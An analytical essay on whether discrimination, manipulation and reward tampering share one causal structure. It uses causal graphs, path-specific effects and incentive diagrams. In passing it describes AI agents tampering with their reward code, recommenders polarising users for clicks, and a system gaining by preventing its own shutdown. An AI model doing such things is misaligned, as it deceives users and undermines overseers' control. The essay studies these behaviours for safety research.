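# Whether discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering are one kind of wrong: influence along forbidden causal paths

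## The claim, and three things it could mean

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Two groups of computer scientists use these graphs to study how automated systems could do wrong. Researchers on algorithmic fairness trace how a trait such as race influences a decision about a person. Researchers on AI safety trace how a system's actions affect its own reward, sometimes through the minds of its users and sometimes through the machinery that computes the reward. Both groups treat some causal paths as forbidden. Given this similarity, one could make the bold claim that discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering are one kind of wrong, namely influence along a forbidden causal path.

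Suppose a university uses a trained model to predict applicants' grades and admits those with the best predictions. The crudest such model takes race as an input. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler one that receives each applicant's high school but not their race. In the paper's hypothetical cohort, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences later grades, so the model might have made a different prediction for the same applicant if they had been of another race.

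The same paper describes a recommender that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests. But a user with polarised opinions may click more predictably, in which case the recommender can earn more reward by polarising the user.

The last case concerns an agent playing a video game for points. An agent here is a program that picks actions to collect reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical agent capable enough to use this bug to maximise its score directly.

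Discrimination is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex that law or morality restricts as a basis for decisions. Much of the debate among fairness researchers is about whether a decision is "because of" race when race affects it through, for example, the high school a person attended. Manipulation has no agreed definition. One definition, from *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, is "intentional and covert influence". For now, it is close enough to take this as deliberately steering what a person believes, wants or does by means the person does not notice.

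Reward tampering is raising the observed reward by influencing the reward channel rather than by doing the intended task. The reward channel is everything between what happens in the world and the reward the system receives, including sensors, code and human feedback. Tampering is narrower than reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. For example, an agent that exploits a loophole in the scoring rules without changing them is reward hacking but not tampering.

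We can see that manipulation and reward tampering overlap without drawing a causal graph. In the tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues count it as reward tampering when a social media algorithm meant to serve useful content manipulates its users' emotions to get more likes. The user's approval is part of the reward channel, so manipulating the user tampers with that channel. Discrimination doesn't overlap with either, which is a reason to expect manipulation and tampering to resemble each other more than either resembles discrimination.

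### How to read a causal graph

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The choice influences attendance, which influences how the students do on the test. The choice also influences the test results directly, perhaps because students at home replay the hard parts.

- lecture online → attendance → test result
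- lecture online → test result

A path is a chain of arrows, all pointing the same way, from one variable to another. Here two paths lead from the lecture to the test. Attendance is a mediator because it lies on one of them.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. Interventions matter because observation alone can mislead. If lecturers mostly go online when flu is going round, low marks after online lectures may come from the flu. If a coin toss decides the format instead, flu no longer influences the choice, so any systematic difference in marks comes from the format.

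A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken in a particular case had another variable been different. For example, this class met in the lecture hall, and we can ask what the same students, with the same talents and health, would have scored had the lecture been online. Answering that requires the rule by which each variable depends on its causes, as well as the arrows. With those rules, we can also ask what the students would have scored had the lecture stayed in the hall but attendance fallen to the level it would have had online. The difference between that score and the actual score is the influence that travels only through attendance. Researchers call the part of an effect that travels only along chosen paths a path-specific effect.

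Now suppose the university rules that a lecture's format may affect marks through the quality of the teaching but not through attendance, because students with jobs or small children cannot choose when to turn up. This forbids one path and allows the other, but it does not change the graph. The arrows stand for facts, or for assumptions about facts, and the ban is a judgement the university adds to them.

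A strict ban on a causal path rules out any influence along it, while a lenient ban rules out only using the path as a means to an end. A lecturer who moves a lecture online because the roof leaks, and thereby empties the hall and lowers the marks, violates the strict ban but not the lenient one.

For the three cases the suspect paths look like this:

- race → high school → predicted grade
- recommended posts → user's opinions → clicks
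- agent's action → scoring code → reward

In the admissions case the path ends at the system's decision. In the other two it begins there.

### Shared notation

The weakest reading of the claim is that the same kind of causal graph can describe discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering. That would be false if researchers could not draw one of the three without distorting it, and discrimination is the most likely to cause trouble. A graph with race as a cause seems to require that we can make sense of intervening on race, that is, setting it from outside and letting everything else follow. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, propose intervening on perceptions of social categories rather than on the immutable categories themselves. They also insist on asking when the imagined change happens. Both points matter in the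 admissions case, because an admissions officer's perception of an applicant's race cannot change which high school the applicant already attended. The path through the high school would need another starting point, so a graph could still describe the case, but it would be slightly different from the one above.

With that reservation, the reading has plenty of support and a history. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposed judging fairness by an explicit causal model, arguing that purely statistical criteria cannot show how unfairness arises. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) went further and claimed that any mathematical definition of fairness can be studied in a causal framework, which makes its hidden assumptions explicit.

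Safety researchers were meanwhile using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with extra nodes for a system's decisions and its objective. The reference list of *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) includes papers on the causal structure of discrimination as well as books and papers on superintelligence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used the diagrams to represent a range of proposed safety designs. In one example, a prediction system can earn reward through a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its answer changes the world in a way that makes the answer score well. The paper notes that two of the designs "break the problematic causal path". By 2020 Carey and colleagues were presenting fairness and manipulation as two applications of one formalism. A year later, in *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues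 offered what they called a common language for analysing incentives, which could be applied to the safety and fairness of AI systems. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a safety paper, also mentions that others had used counterfactuals to encode fairness towards individuals.

The most recent restatement is in Benthall and Lujan's *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which lists reward tampering, proxies for protected categories, recommenders that polarise their users, and manipulation among the problems researchers have modelled with this family of graphs. Its own worked examples, however, are about a consumer deciding how much to spend and save. The notation is useful because it applies so widely, but for the same reason, the fact that two problems can be written in it is no evidence that they are morally alike. *Incentive-Responsive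 Agents* (2026) makes a related point when it calls the incentive analysis of Everitt and colleagues "descriptive", meaning that it shows what the system in a given graph has an incentive to do.

### Shared test

The claim could also mean, more strongly, that one calculation detects all three wrongs and one kind of remedy removes them. To support this, someone would have to show that a single quantity is zero in innocent cases and non-zero in clear cases of discrimination, manipulation and tampering, and that a single kind of change to the system brings it to zero. The reading would be weaker if researchers needed a separate quantity for one of the three, or found that a remedy for one did nothing for another.

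*Agent Incentives* uses a shared vocabulary for both cases but tests them differently. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the admissions model's prediction varies with race under every optimal policy, and whether the recommender can gain clicks by influencing the user's opinions. Their remedies also differ. They remove the admissions model's access to the applicant's high school, but change the recommender's reward so that it depends on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes instead of actual clicks.

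Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, come much closer to a shared test, though only for manipulation and reward tampering. They define delicate state as a part of the world for which a reward is hard to specify and which deliberate influence can easily damage. A person's political beliefs can be delicate state, and so can the code that computes a reward. They propose training the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate state, and they show that several earlier proposals, some against tampering and some against the manipulation of preferences, are versions of this idea.

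Farquhar and colleagues do not include discrimination among their cases. The mathematics would allow it, since fairness researchers also use path-specific effects, but the two fields enforce different bans. Farquhar and colleagues enforce a lenient one, and say that a system trained their way may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. Counterfactual fairness is stricter because it requires that the decision about a person would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. An admissions model fails this condition if changing an applicant's race would change the prediction, whether or not anything is gained from the difference.

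The fairness condition has also been applied in the other direction, to reward models. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second model that has learned from human ratings to score answers, and reward models tend to overrate features such as length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) represents this as a direct path from an irrelevant variable to the rating and requires counterfactual invariance, meaning that the score should stay the same when only the irrelevant variable changes. If that variable is race instead of length, the requirement has the same form as the fairness condition. Because it is hard to write the same 100-word answer in 50 words, the method enforces a statistical independence that invariance implies but that does not guarantee invariance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applied the same principle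 to length and sycophancy, and its reward model's scores depended on them substantially less than those of strong competitors. This is evidence that a test from one field can be used in the other, but the method corrects a faulty reward model, which is one source of reward hacking, and does not stop an agent from rewriting the code that computes its reward.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) offers a still broader diagnosis. It traces reward hacking, language models' confident falsehoods and failures on unfamiliar data to "causal blindness", meaning that the systems have learned correlations where they needed causes. The paper gives each of these three failures a different statistical remedy, and neither discrimination nor manipulation is among them. Causal blindness also fits reward tampering poorly, because an agent that rewrites its own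 score exploits an accurate understanding of cause and effect.

### Shared wrong

On the strongest reading, discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering are each wrong *because* influence flowed along a forbidden path. This goes further than saying that they share a test and a remedy, since they could share both and still be wrong for unrelated reasons. Influenza and malaria, for example, both cause fevers that a thermometer detects and the same tablet brings down, but they are different diseases.

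Evidence for this reading would be pairs of cases that match in harm, consent, intention and secrecy, but get different moral verdicts because they differ in the causal path. A defender would also need a single account of why the paths are forbidden that covers discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering. Without one, the reading may be circular, since a path that is forbidden only because influence along it is wrong cannot explain the wrong. A critic could point to influence along the same path that wrongs nobody, or to a wrong that persists after designers have blocked the path. The reward model that overrates long answers is a minor example in the critic's favor, because it fails a condition with the same form as counterfactual fairness but wrongs nobody.

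Neither *Agent Incentives* nor *Path-Specific Objectives* argues that discrimination, manipulation and reward tampering are one kind of wrong, and some of the material in *Path-Specific Objectives* counts against the claim. Farquhar and colleagues offer one remedy for states that are hard to write a reward for, but the reasons they give for the difficulty have little in common. It may be unethical to rank political views, a reward function whose code has been modified might no longer penalise the modification, and the law may forbid deliberately influencing an asset's market price.

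The most likely place to find a stronger statement is the Causal Incentives Working Group's writing for a wider audience. The group is made up of researchers connected with these papers who aim at "safe and fair AI algorithms". Its 2023 Alignment Forum series, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, explains how causality "underpins" fairness, incentives and much else. The opening post, *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* by Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, lists concepts that build on causality. Harm, manipulation and deception share an entry, which concerns how someone's well-being, actions or beliefs were influenced, usually with intent. Fairness has its own entry, which concerns how a decision responds to traits such as gender or race. The list also includes robust generalisation, which is not a wrong, so being on the list cannot be what makes something wrong.

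Everitt, Fox and colleagues come closest to the phrase "forbidden path" in a later post, *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, where they write that we do not want gender to influence a hiring decision, "at least not along particular paths". Elsewhere in the post, they group user manipulation and reward tampering under a different kind of incentive, but they draw no moral conclusion from the parallel.

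The group's tutorial at a 2023 conference on uncertainty in AI keeps the same division. The slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, cover fairness in one part and label the paths from gender to a prediction as fair or unfair. They cover the manipulation of preferences in another part, titled "Unethical influence". Despite its moral title, that part's summary claims only that causal diagrams can model such influence and that remedies exist. An abstract by Fox and Everitt, in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, promises causal definitions of fairness, intent and harm, and lists preference manipulation among the risks from AI, but it does not say that unfairness and manipulation are wrong for the same reason.

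*Safe AI and Moral AI* suggests a reason to doubt that the three are one kind of wrong, though it is not about causal graphs. It argues that safety and moral alignment are distinct targets, and that avoiding large-scale harm should come first when they conflict. If so, an agent that rewrites its score in a video game and harms no one might raise a safety concern without having wronged anybody. The applicant whom the university rejected because of race, however, has a moral complaint.

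## How influence along a single causal path is measured

To ban influence along one path while allowing it along another, we need to measure the two separately. Holding variables fixed isolates only some paths. In the lecture example, if we hold attendance fixed, any change in marks must have come along the direct arrow from lecture to test. But no variable lies on the direct arrow, so we can't isolate the path through attendance in the same way. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2001) solved this by changing the value of the cause that each arrow carries instead of fixing variables.

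Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, apply the idea to a hypothetical college. Race influences an applicant's educational opportunities. These influence both how well prepared the applicant is and how well they do on the admissions test, and preparation also influences the test score. The admissions committee sees only race and the test score. Suppose it objects to one path, because that path reflects coaching for the test and not academic preparation:

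- race → educational opportunities → test score → decision

Measuring the influence along this path takes four steps.

1. Choose a reference value and a new value for the cause. Here the reference value is the applicant's actual race and the new value is another race.
2. Work out every variable with the cause at its reference value.
3. Work through the graph again, sending the new value along the chosen path only. The test score now reflects the opportunities the applicant would have had with the new race. Preparation keeps its reference value, and so does the race that the committee sees, because the arrows leading to them are not on the path. The applicant's talent and luck stay the same throughout.
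4. Compare the new decision with the reference decision. The difference is the path-specific effect.

The applicant in the third step could not exist, since their test score comes from one set of opportunities and their preparation from another. The effect can still be defined, but this mismatch makes it hard to learn from data.

### Direct and indirect effects

The simplest case has a cause A, a mediator M and an outcome Y, with one path from A to Y through M and one direct arrow. Write a₀ for the reference value of A and a₁ for the new value. M(a₀) is the value M would take if A were a₀, and Y(a₁, m) is the value Y would take if A were a₁ and M were m. Putting one inside the other gives a nested counterfactual, Y(a₁, M(a₀)), which is the value Y would take if A were a₁ but M had the value it would have had under a₀. Pearl's three effects are then:

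- total effect = Y(a₁, M(a₁)) − Y(a₀, M(a₀))
- direct effect = Y(a₁, M(a₀)) − Y(a₀, M(a₀))
- indirect effect = Y(a₀, M(a₁)) − Y(a₀, M(a₀))

For a population, researchers average these differences over its members. In Pearl's hiring example, A is sex, with male as the reference value, and M is qualifications. The direct effect is how the hiring of men would change if employers treated their applications as if women had sent them. The indirect effect is how it would change if men instead had the qualifications of women.

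Suppose that M = 2A and Y = 3A + 4M + AM, with no noise, and that A moves from 0 to 1. M then moves from 0 to 2, and Y can take four values, depending on which value of A each path carries.

| | M as under A = 0 | M as under A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct arrow carries A = 0** | 0 | 8 |
| **Direct arrow carries A = 1** | 3 | 13 |

The total effect is 13, but the direct effect of 3 and the indirect effect of 8 add up to only 11. The remaining 2 comes from the term AM, which is zero unless both paths carry the new value. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls this part the mediated interaction. Without the AM term, the total effect would also be 11.

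The remainder can even be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates a protein and then combines with it to fight a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works.

### Who gets the remainder

We could avoid the remainder by measuring one of the effects differently. If we switch M first and then the direct arrow, the second switch takes Y from 8 to 13, so the direct effect is 5, and 5 + 8 = 13. If we switch the direct arrow first and then M, the indirect effect is 10, and 3 + 10 = 13. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call this choice "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts. With two mediators, where the first can influence the second, they count 24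 ways to split a total effect among its paths.

Researchers define the indirect effect differently. In our example, it is 8 by Pearl's definition. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) and *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) use definitions that make it 10. The first of these papers uses path-specific effects to define when a decision is fair.

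The choice of reference group can also determine whether there is any direct influence at all. Drop the term 3A, so that Y = 4M + AM, and suppose that A is a protected attribute and the law forbids its direct influence. Starting from A = 0, the direct effect is zero, because M is zero and AM therefore stays zero when the direct arrow is switched to 1. Starting from A = 1, switching the direct arrow to 0 lowers Y from 10 to 8. Whether the decision rule breaks the law therefore depends on which group we take as the reference.

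We could instead hold M at the same level for everybody, which gives what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. But we then have to choose the level, and the choice can change the result. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug has no direct effect if we hold aspirin at the patient's untreated level, but it does have one if we give the patient aspirin with or without the drug.

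### When experiments cannot give the answer

So far we have known the equations, but researchers studying real people usually have only data, and for some paths even perfect experiments are not enough to measure the effect. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates this with AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose we want to know how AZT affects survival, leaving out any effect it has by leading patients to take antibiotics. Pneumonia also harms survival directly, so we would need to know how a patient would fare with the pneumonia they get on AZT and the antibiotics they would have taken for any pneumonia they had without it. No experiment shows us both for the same patient. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because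 in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a recanting witness here, after a witness who changes their story. A recanting witness is a variable that the cause influences along a chosen path, and that influences the outcome along both a chosen path and an unchosen one. They prove that if there is such a variable, even the results of all possible experiments do not determine the path-specific effect. If there is none, experiments do determine it, provided no unmeasured factor influences more than one variable in the graph.

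Farquhar and colleagues appear to state this theorem the wrong way round in their safety paper. They write that experiments cannot identify the effect if and only if "there is no node" of this kind, where the original has "there exists a node". This is probably a slip of wording, because they point out such a node in their own graph, and their conclusion that experiments cannot identify the effects they need follows from the original theorem.

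The proof uses two models that give the same results in every experiment. Suppose the witness is either 0 or 1, and there are three equally common types of people. In the first model, changing the cause from 0 to 1 flips the witness for everyone, from 0 to 1 for one type and from 1 to 0 for the other two. In the second model, the witness is always 1 for one type, always 0 for another, and goes from 1 to 0 for the third. In both models, the witness is 1 for two thirds of people when the cause is 0 and for one third when the cause is 1. But the path-specific effect depends on how many people would have a witness of 0 whether the cause is 0 or 1, which is nobody in the first model and a third of people in the second. When Avin and colleagues add the same outcome to both models, influence along the chosen path raises the outcome's probability from 5/6 to 1 in the first model and leaves it at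 5/6 in the second.

The college graph also contains a recanting witness, educational opportunity. It influences the test score both directly, a path the committee objects to, and through preparation, a path the committee accepts. Without further assumptions, the committee could have perfect experimental data and still not know whether race influences its decisions along the forbidden path.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

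One such assumption is that the cause shifts the witness by the same amount for everyone, as in a linear model. If we know an applicant's actual opportunities and the size of the shift, we can calculate the opportunities they would have had if they were of another race. Andrews and Didelez describe a weaker assumption, that changing the cause never changes anyone's rank, which also works for a witness measured on a continuous scale. An applicant with better opportunities than another would still have better ones if both were of another race. Both assumptions are about how the same person would fare in two conditions, but we only ever see one.

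Even without a recanting witness, researchers need an assumption of this kind. They usually estimate the average of Y(a₁, M(a₀)) by finding the average outcome at each level of M among people with A = a₁, then weighting these averages by how common each level is among people with A = a₀. In the simplest case, this works if the value M would take under a₀ is independent of the value Y would take under a₁ with M held at a given level. Researchers call this cross-world independence because the two values belong to different hypothetical worlds. It holds if the unmeasured influences on M are independent of those on Y, as Pearl's formula for ordinary data requires.

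Andrews and Didelez show how the assumption could fail unnoticed. They consider how much of the benefit of knee replacement comes from faster walking, and imagine a gene that slows walking in people who still have their own knees and causes scarring in people who have had surgery. The gene can't affect an artificial knee, and people without surgery have no surgical scars, so it does not distort the relation between walking speed and quality of life in either group. But the nested counterfactual combines quality of life after surgery with walking speed without surgery, and the gene influences both. In the worst plausible case they tried with a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the usual formula gave −0.017.

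To check the assumption, someone would have to observe a patient without surgery, return them to exactly their earlier condition and then operate. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) reports the critics' main complaint, that even an experiment cannot verify the assumption. Researchers can drop the assumption and calculate the range of effects consistent with the data. In the knee example the range runs from −0.424 to 0.566, so the direct effect could be good or bad.

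*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives a reason to think the complaint is too sweeping. It describes experiments that send a new value of a cause to some of the mechanisms it influences and leave the original value in place for others. Changing the name on a job application is roughly such an experiment, since the employer perceives a different race while the applicant's education stays the same. Such an experiment can produce Y(a₁, M(a₀)) directly. It does not help with a recanting witness, because the same mechanism would have to run twice for the same person, once with each value.

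Others change the question, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) reviews two common substitutes. One gives each person a value of M drawn at random from those that occur under a₀, instead of the value that person would have had under a₀. This measures the effect of changing the distribution of M, but not how much of the original effect travelled through M. The other splits the cause into two components, one acting only through M and the other only outside it. That may suit a vaccine in which some ingredients produce immunity and others cause side effects, but it is harder to say what the two components of a person's race would be.

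Influence along a single path is easier to measure in a simulation, because a programmer can rerun it with the same random draws and a different action, and see both values that nobody can observe together in real life. Farquhar and colleagues note that the necessary independence can be assumed in simulated environments, which matters for their proposal to train systems on path-specific effects. The measured effect is exact for the simulated users, but it applies to real users only if the simulation correctly represents how each of them would have reacted.

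### What the method takes as given

The four steps start from a graph that someone has already drawn. In the knee example, if the graph leaves out scarring, the harm from scars counts as part of surgery's direct effect. If the graph includes it, scarring is a mediator with its own path. Andrews and Didelez assume that scars do not slow walking, but a researcher who thought they did would add an arrow from scarring to walking, and scarring would become a recanting witness.

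Someone also has to choose the reference value. In our arithmetic example, the direct effect was 3 under one choice and 5 under another. Someone has to list the forbidden paths too, because the graph is the same whichever paths we forbid, as in the lecture example.

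## Influence into a decision and influence out of it

The graphs so far do not separate what a system chooses from what merely happens, and they leave out what the system's objective rewards. Causal influence diagrams add both by using three kinds of node:

- a decision node is a choice the system makes
- a utility node is something its objective rewards, and no arrows leave it
- a chance node is any other variable

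An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, meaning the system has access to that variable when it decides. A policy is a rule for choosing based on this information, and it is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility. Once we fix a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, so we can ask the usual counterfactual questions. The diagrams are still in use; *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

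In the admissions diagram of Everitt and colleagues, the predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school:

- race → high school → quality of education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

In their recommender diagram, the posts are the decision and clicks are the utility. The recommender sees only a model of the user's opinions:

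- original opinions → model of opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

### What an optimal decision responds to

A policy responds to a variable if intervening on the variable would change the decision in at least one case. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Requiring this of every optimal policy excludes responses that the objective does not reward. For example, a badly trained predictor might give women lower scores even though a predictor that ignores gender would be just as accurate.

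We can check whether a variable in a diagram could have a response incentive in two steps. First, we remove the useless information links. A link is useless if the variable observed through it adds no information about the system's utility once the system knows its other observations. Second, we look for a directed path from the variable we are checking to the decision. If there is none, that variable cannot have a response incentive.

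In the admissions diagram, gender has no connection with grades, so its link to the predicted grade is removed. The link from high school stays because the school influences the quality of education and therefore the grade. This leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade, so race can have a response incentive but gender cannot.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing the attribute would not change the probability of any decision, whereas a decision responds to the attribute if changing it would change the decision in some single case. Suppose two grades are equally good predictions for an applicant, and the model tosses a coin to choose between them. Heads means a B and tails means a C, but the grades would be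 swapped if the applicant's race were different. Each grade has the same probability either way, so the model is fair by this definition, but it still responds to race because the same toss would give a different grade.

The proof closes this gap by replacing the coin toss with a fixed rule, such as always choosing the lower of the two grades. Both grades were optimal, so the new policy is optimal too, and it no longer responds to race. So whenever some optimal policy is fair, some optimal policy does not respond to race, and there is no response incentive.

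The result is more specific than the one in *Counterfactual Fairness*, which shows that a decision can be unfair with respect to an attribute only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. Both race and gender have such a path in the original diagram, so unfairness with respect to either is possible, but only unfairness with respect to race is incentivised.

Hiding the high school from the model removes this incentive, but in this small diagram it leaves gender as the only input. Gender doesn't help predict grades here, so the model can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone. A real admissions model would have other inputs, and each could open a new path from race to the prediction.

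Race influences grades only through the school. While the model can see an applicant's school, learning the applicant's race would therefore not improve its predictions, yet the model has an incentive to respond to race. Hiding the school removes that incentive, but knowing race would then improve the predictions.

Carey and colleagues discuss a test that would call an incentive unfair only if the sensitive attribute has a response incentive and the model would also gain by learning it. In their example, a model predicts car accidents from a driver's address, which race influences, and the address affects how many accidents get recorded. Race has a response incentive, but the model would gain nothing by learning it, so the incentive is not unfair by this test. The same would be true of the admissions model. The theorem therefore shows when an objective rewards counterfactual unfairness, but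 people who define unfairness differently could disagree that the incentive is unfair.

### What a system can gain by influencing

A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it has no move that brings this about. Carey and colleagues use this example to illustrate that a system has a control incentive over a variable only if controlling it would be useful and the system is able to do so. The graphical test is a directed path from the decision, through the variable, to a utility node.

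The recommender's path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks passes this test. The user's original opinions fail it because the posts cannot change what the user thought before seeing them.

Basing the reward on the separate click model described earlier removes this incentive, because the influenced opinions then have no path to the utility. The recommender still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, so it selects posts that suit the user. Those posts may change the user's opinions, but the changes don't increase the recommender's reward.

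This works only if the click model predicts what the original user would click. If its predictions include the effect of earlier posts on the user, polarising posts may again earn more reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. Carey and colleagues mention training it on data in which each user sees only one post.

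The same test covers reward tampering, since the scoring code lies between the agent's action and its reward. It also extends to longer tasks. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. The paper proves that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while an agent trained by its method has one only on the current step's state and rewards.

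### A control incentive is an indirect effect

The formal definition of a control incentive uses the nested counterfactual from the previous section. Here U is utility, X is the variable and d is an alternative decision. U(X(d)) is the utility the system would get if it kept its actual decision but X took the value it would have had under d. In a given situation, there is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes the expected value of U(X(d)) differ from that of U. Everitt and colleagues omit the words "some d" from their 2021 definition. Carey and colleagues had included them a year earlier, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) restores them.

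This difference is Pearl's indirect effect, with the decision as the cause, X as the mediator and utility as the outcome. The reference value is the decision the optimal policy makes. Suppose balanced posts leave a user moderate, polarising posts polarise them, and the expected clicks are as follows:

| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| **Balanced posts** | 5 | 3 |
| **Polarising posts** | 4 | 8 |

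A recommender rewarded for actual clicks chooses polarising posts because they earn 8, while balanced posts earn 5. If it showed the same polarising posts but the user stayed moderate, it would earn 4. The indirect effect is 4 − 8 = −4, so there is a control incentive. If the recommender is instead rewarded for the number of clicks a moderate user would give, balanced posts earn 5 and polarising posts earn 4, so it chooses balanced posts. Changing the user's opinions would leave its reward at 5, so the indirect effect is zero.

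Under the definition, there is a control incentive whenever the two utilities differ, regardless of which is higher. If the top row of the table were 9 and 12, the best policy would be to show balanced posts, because 9 is more than 8, and the user would stay moderate. But balanced posts shown to a polarised user would earn 12, so there would still be a control incentive on the user's opinions, even though the best policy leaves them alone. A control incentive is therefore broader than an intention to manipulate.

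### Upstream and downstream

The two incentives put the suspect variable on opposite sides of the decision.

| | Discrimination | Manipulation and reward tampering |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect variable** | race | user's opinions, scoring code |
| **Position** | upstream of the decision | between the decision and utility |
| **Its part in the effect** | cause | mediator |
| **The decision's part** | outcome | cause |
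| **Incentive to check for** | response | control |

For a single decision, no variable can have both incentives. A response incentive needs a path from the variable to the decision, and a control incentive needs a path from the decision to the variable. Together they would form a loop, which these diagrams do not allow. This is why the recommender diagram has separate nodes for the user's original and influenced opinions. We want the recommender to respond to the original opinions without gaining by changing the influenced ones.

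Neither incentive is bad in itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that we may want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it shuts down when told to. Hammond and colleagues describe another desirable response incentive, in a robot that helps a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The person's preferences influence their actions, which the robot observes, so the robot has an incentive to respond to those preferences. Control incentives can also be harmless, as with an autopilot's incentive to control the aircraft's altitude.

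Whether influence involving a given object is acceptable can also depend on its direction. We want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but a system that can gain by stopping anyone from pressing the button is dangerous. So the ban has to specify both which variables are suspect and whether the influence runs into the decision or out of it.

### Can we redraw the graph to remove the difference?

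If we ignore which nodes are decisions, race → high school → predicted grade has the same structure as posts → opinions → clicks. Each has a cause, a mediator and an outcome, so the same formulas for path-specific effects apply. This supports using the same notation for both, but the two look alike only because we have left out which node the system chooses.

Reversing an arrow to remove an incentive does not help, because arrows stand for facts about causes. Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy but differ in the direction of one arrow. Only the diagram with the true direction gives the right incentives. Data in which race and high school are correlated would also fit an arrow from school to race. Race would have no response incentive in that diagram, but the diagram would be wrong, because attending a school does not change anyone's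 race.

A more promising idea is to move the decision earlier by treating the choice of the whole policy as the decision, which these diagrams allow. The predicted grade then becomes a chance node, influenced by the chosen policy and by the applicant's school. Now the unfair influence happens downstream of the decision, as manipulation does. No choice of policy changes anyone's race, so race is still not a mediator and there is no control incentive on it. There is no response incentive either, because the designers choose the policy before they see any applicant. The predicted grade does have a control incentive, but it would have one in a fair system too. Redrawing the graph this way therefore leaves both tests unable to detect the discrimination, and doesn't make it a form of manipulation.

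The upstream picture of discrimination is harder to apply when the protected attribute comes after the decision. In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) describe an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of a worker's work and on their hours. Parental leave reduces hours, and the employer can partly predict it from an application that reveals gender and age. If parental leave is the protected attribute, no causal path leads from it to the hiring decision, because leave that someone takes later does not influence their application. Every hiring policy is therefore counterfactually fair, even a policy of rejecting applicants who are predicted to take leave.

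Jørgensen and colleagues look for the unfairness in the objective. They first pick "essential features", which are legitimate to use even if they correlate with the protected attribute. Here the essential feature is quality of work. They then ask whether an employer who knew this feature could still gain by learning whether a worker had taken parental leave. If so, the objective is unfair. One of their remedies replaces hours worked with the difference between a worker's hours and the average for people with the same leave status.

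In this example, the remedy changes the objective instead of hiding an input, as the separate click model does for the recommender, so discrimination and manipulation can have the same kind of remedy. But the employer acts on an inference about the protected attribute, and the attribute itself does not influence the decision. If this is discrimination, then discrimination is not always influence along a forbidden path from the protected attribute. A defender could reply that the forbidden path starts from gender or age, which do influence the application. That reply would count the employer's decision as wrong, but because of gender or age, when the complaint was about parental leave.

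### Diagrams can only rule incentives out

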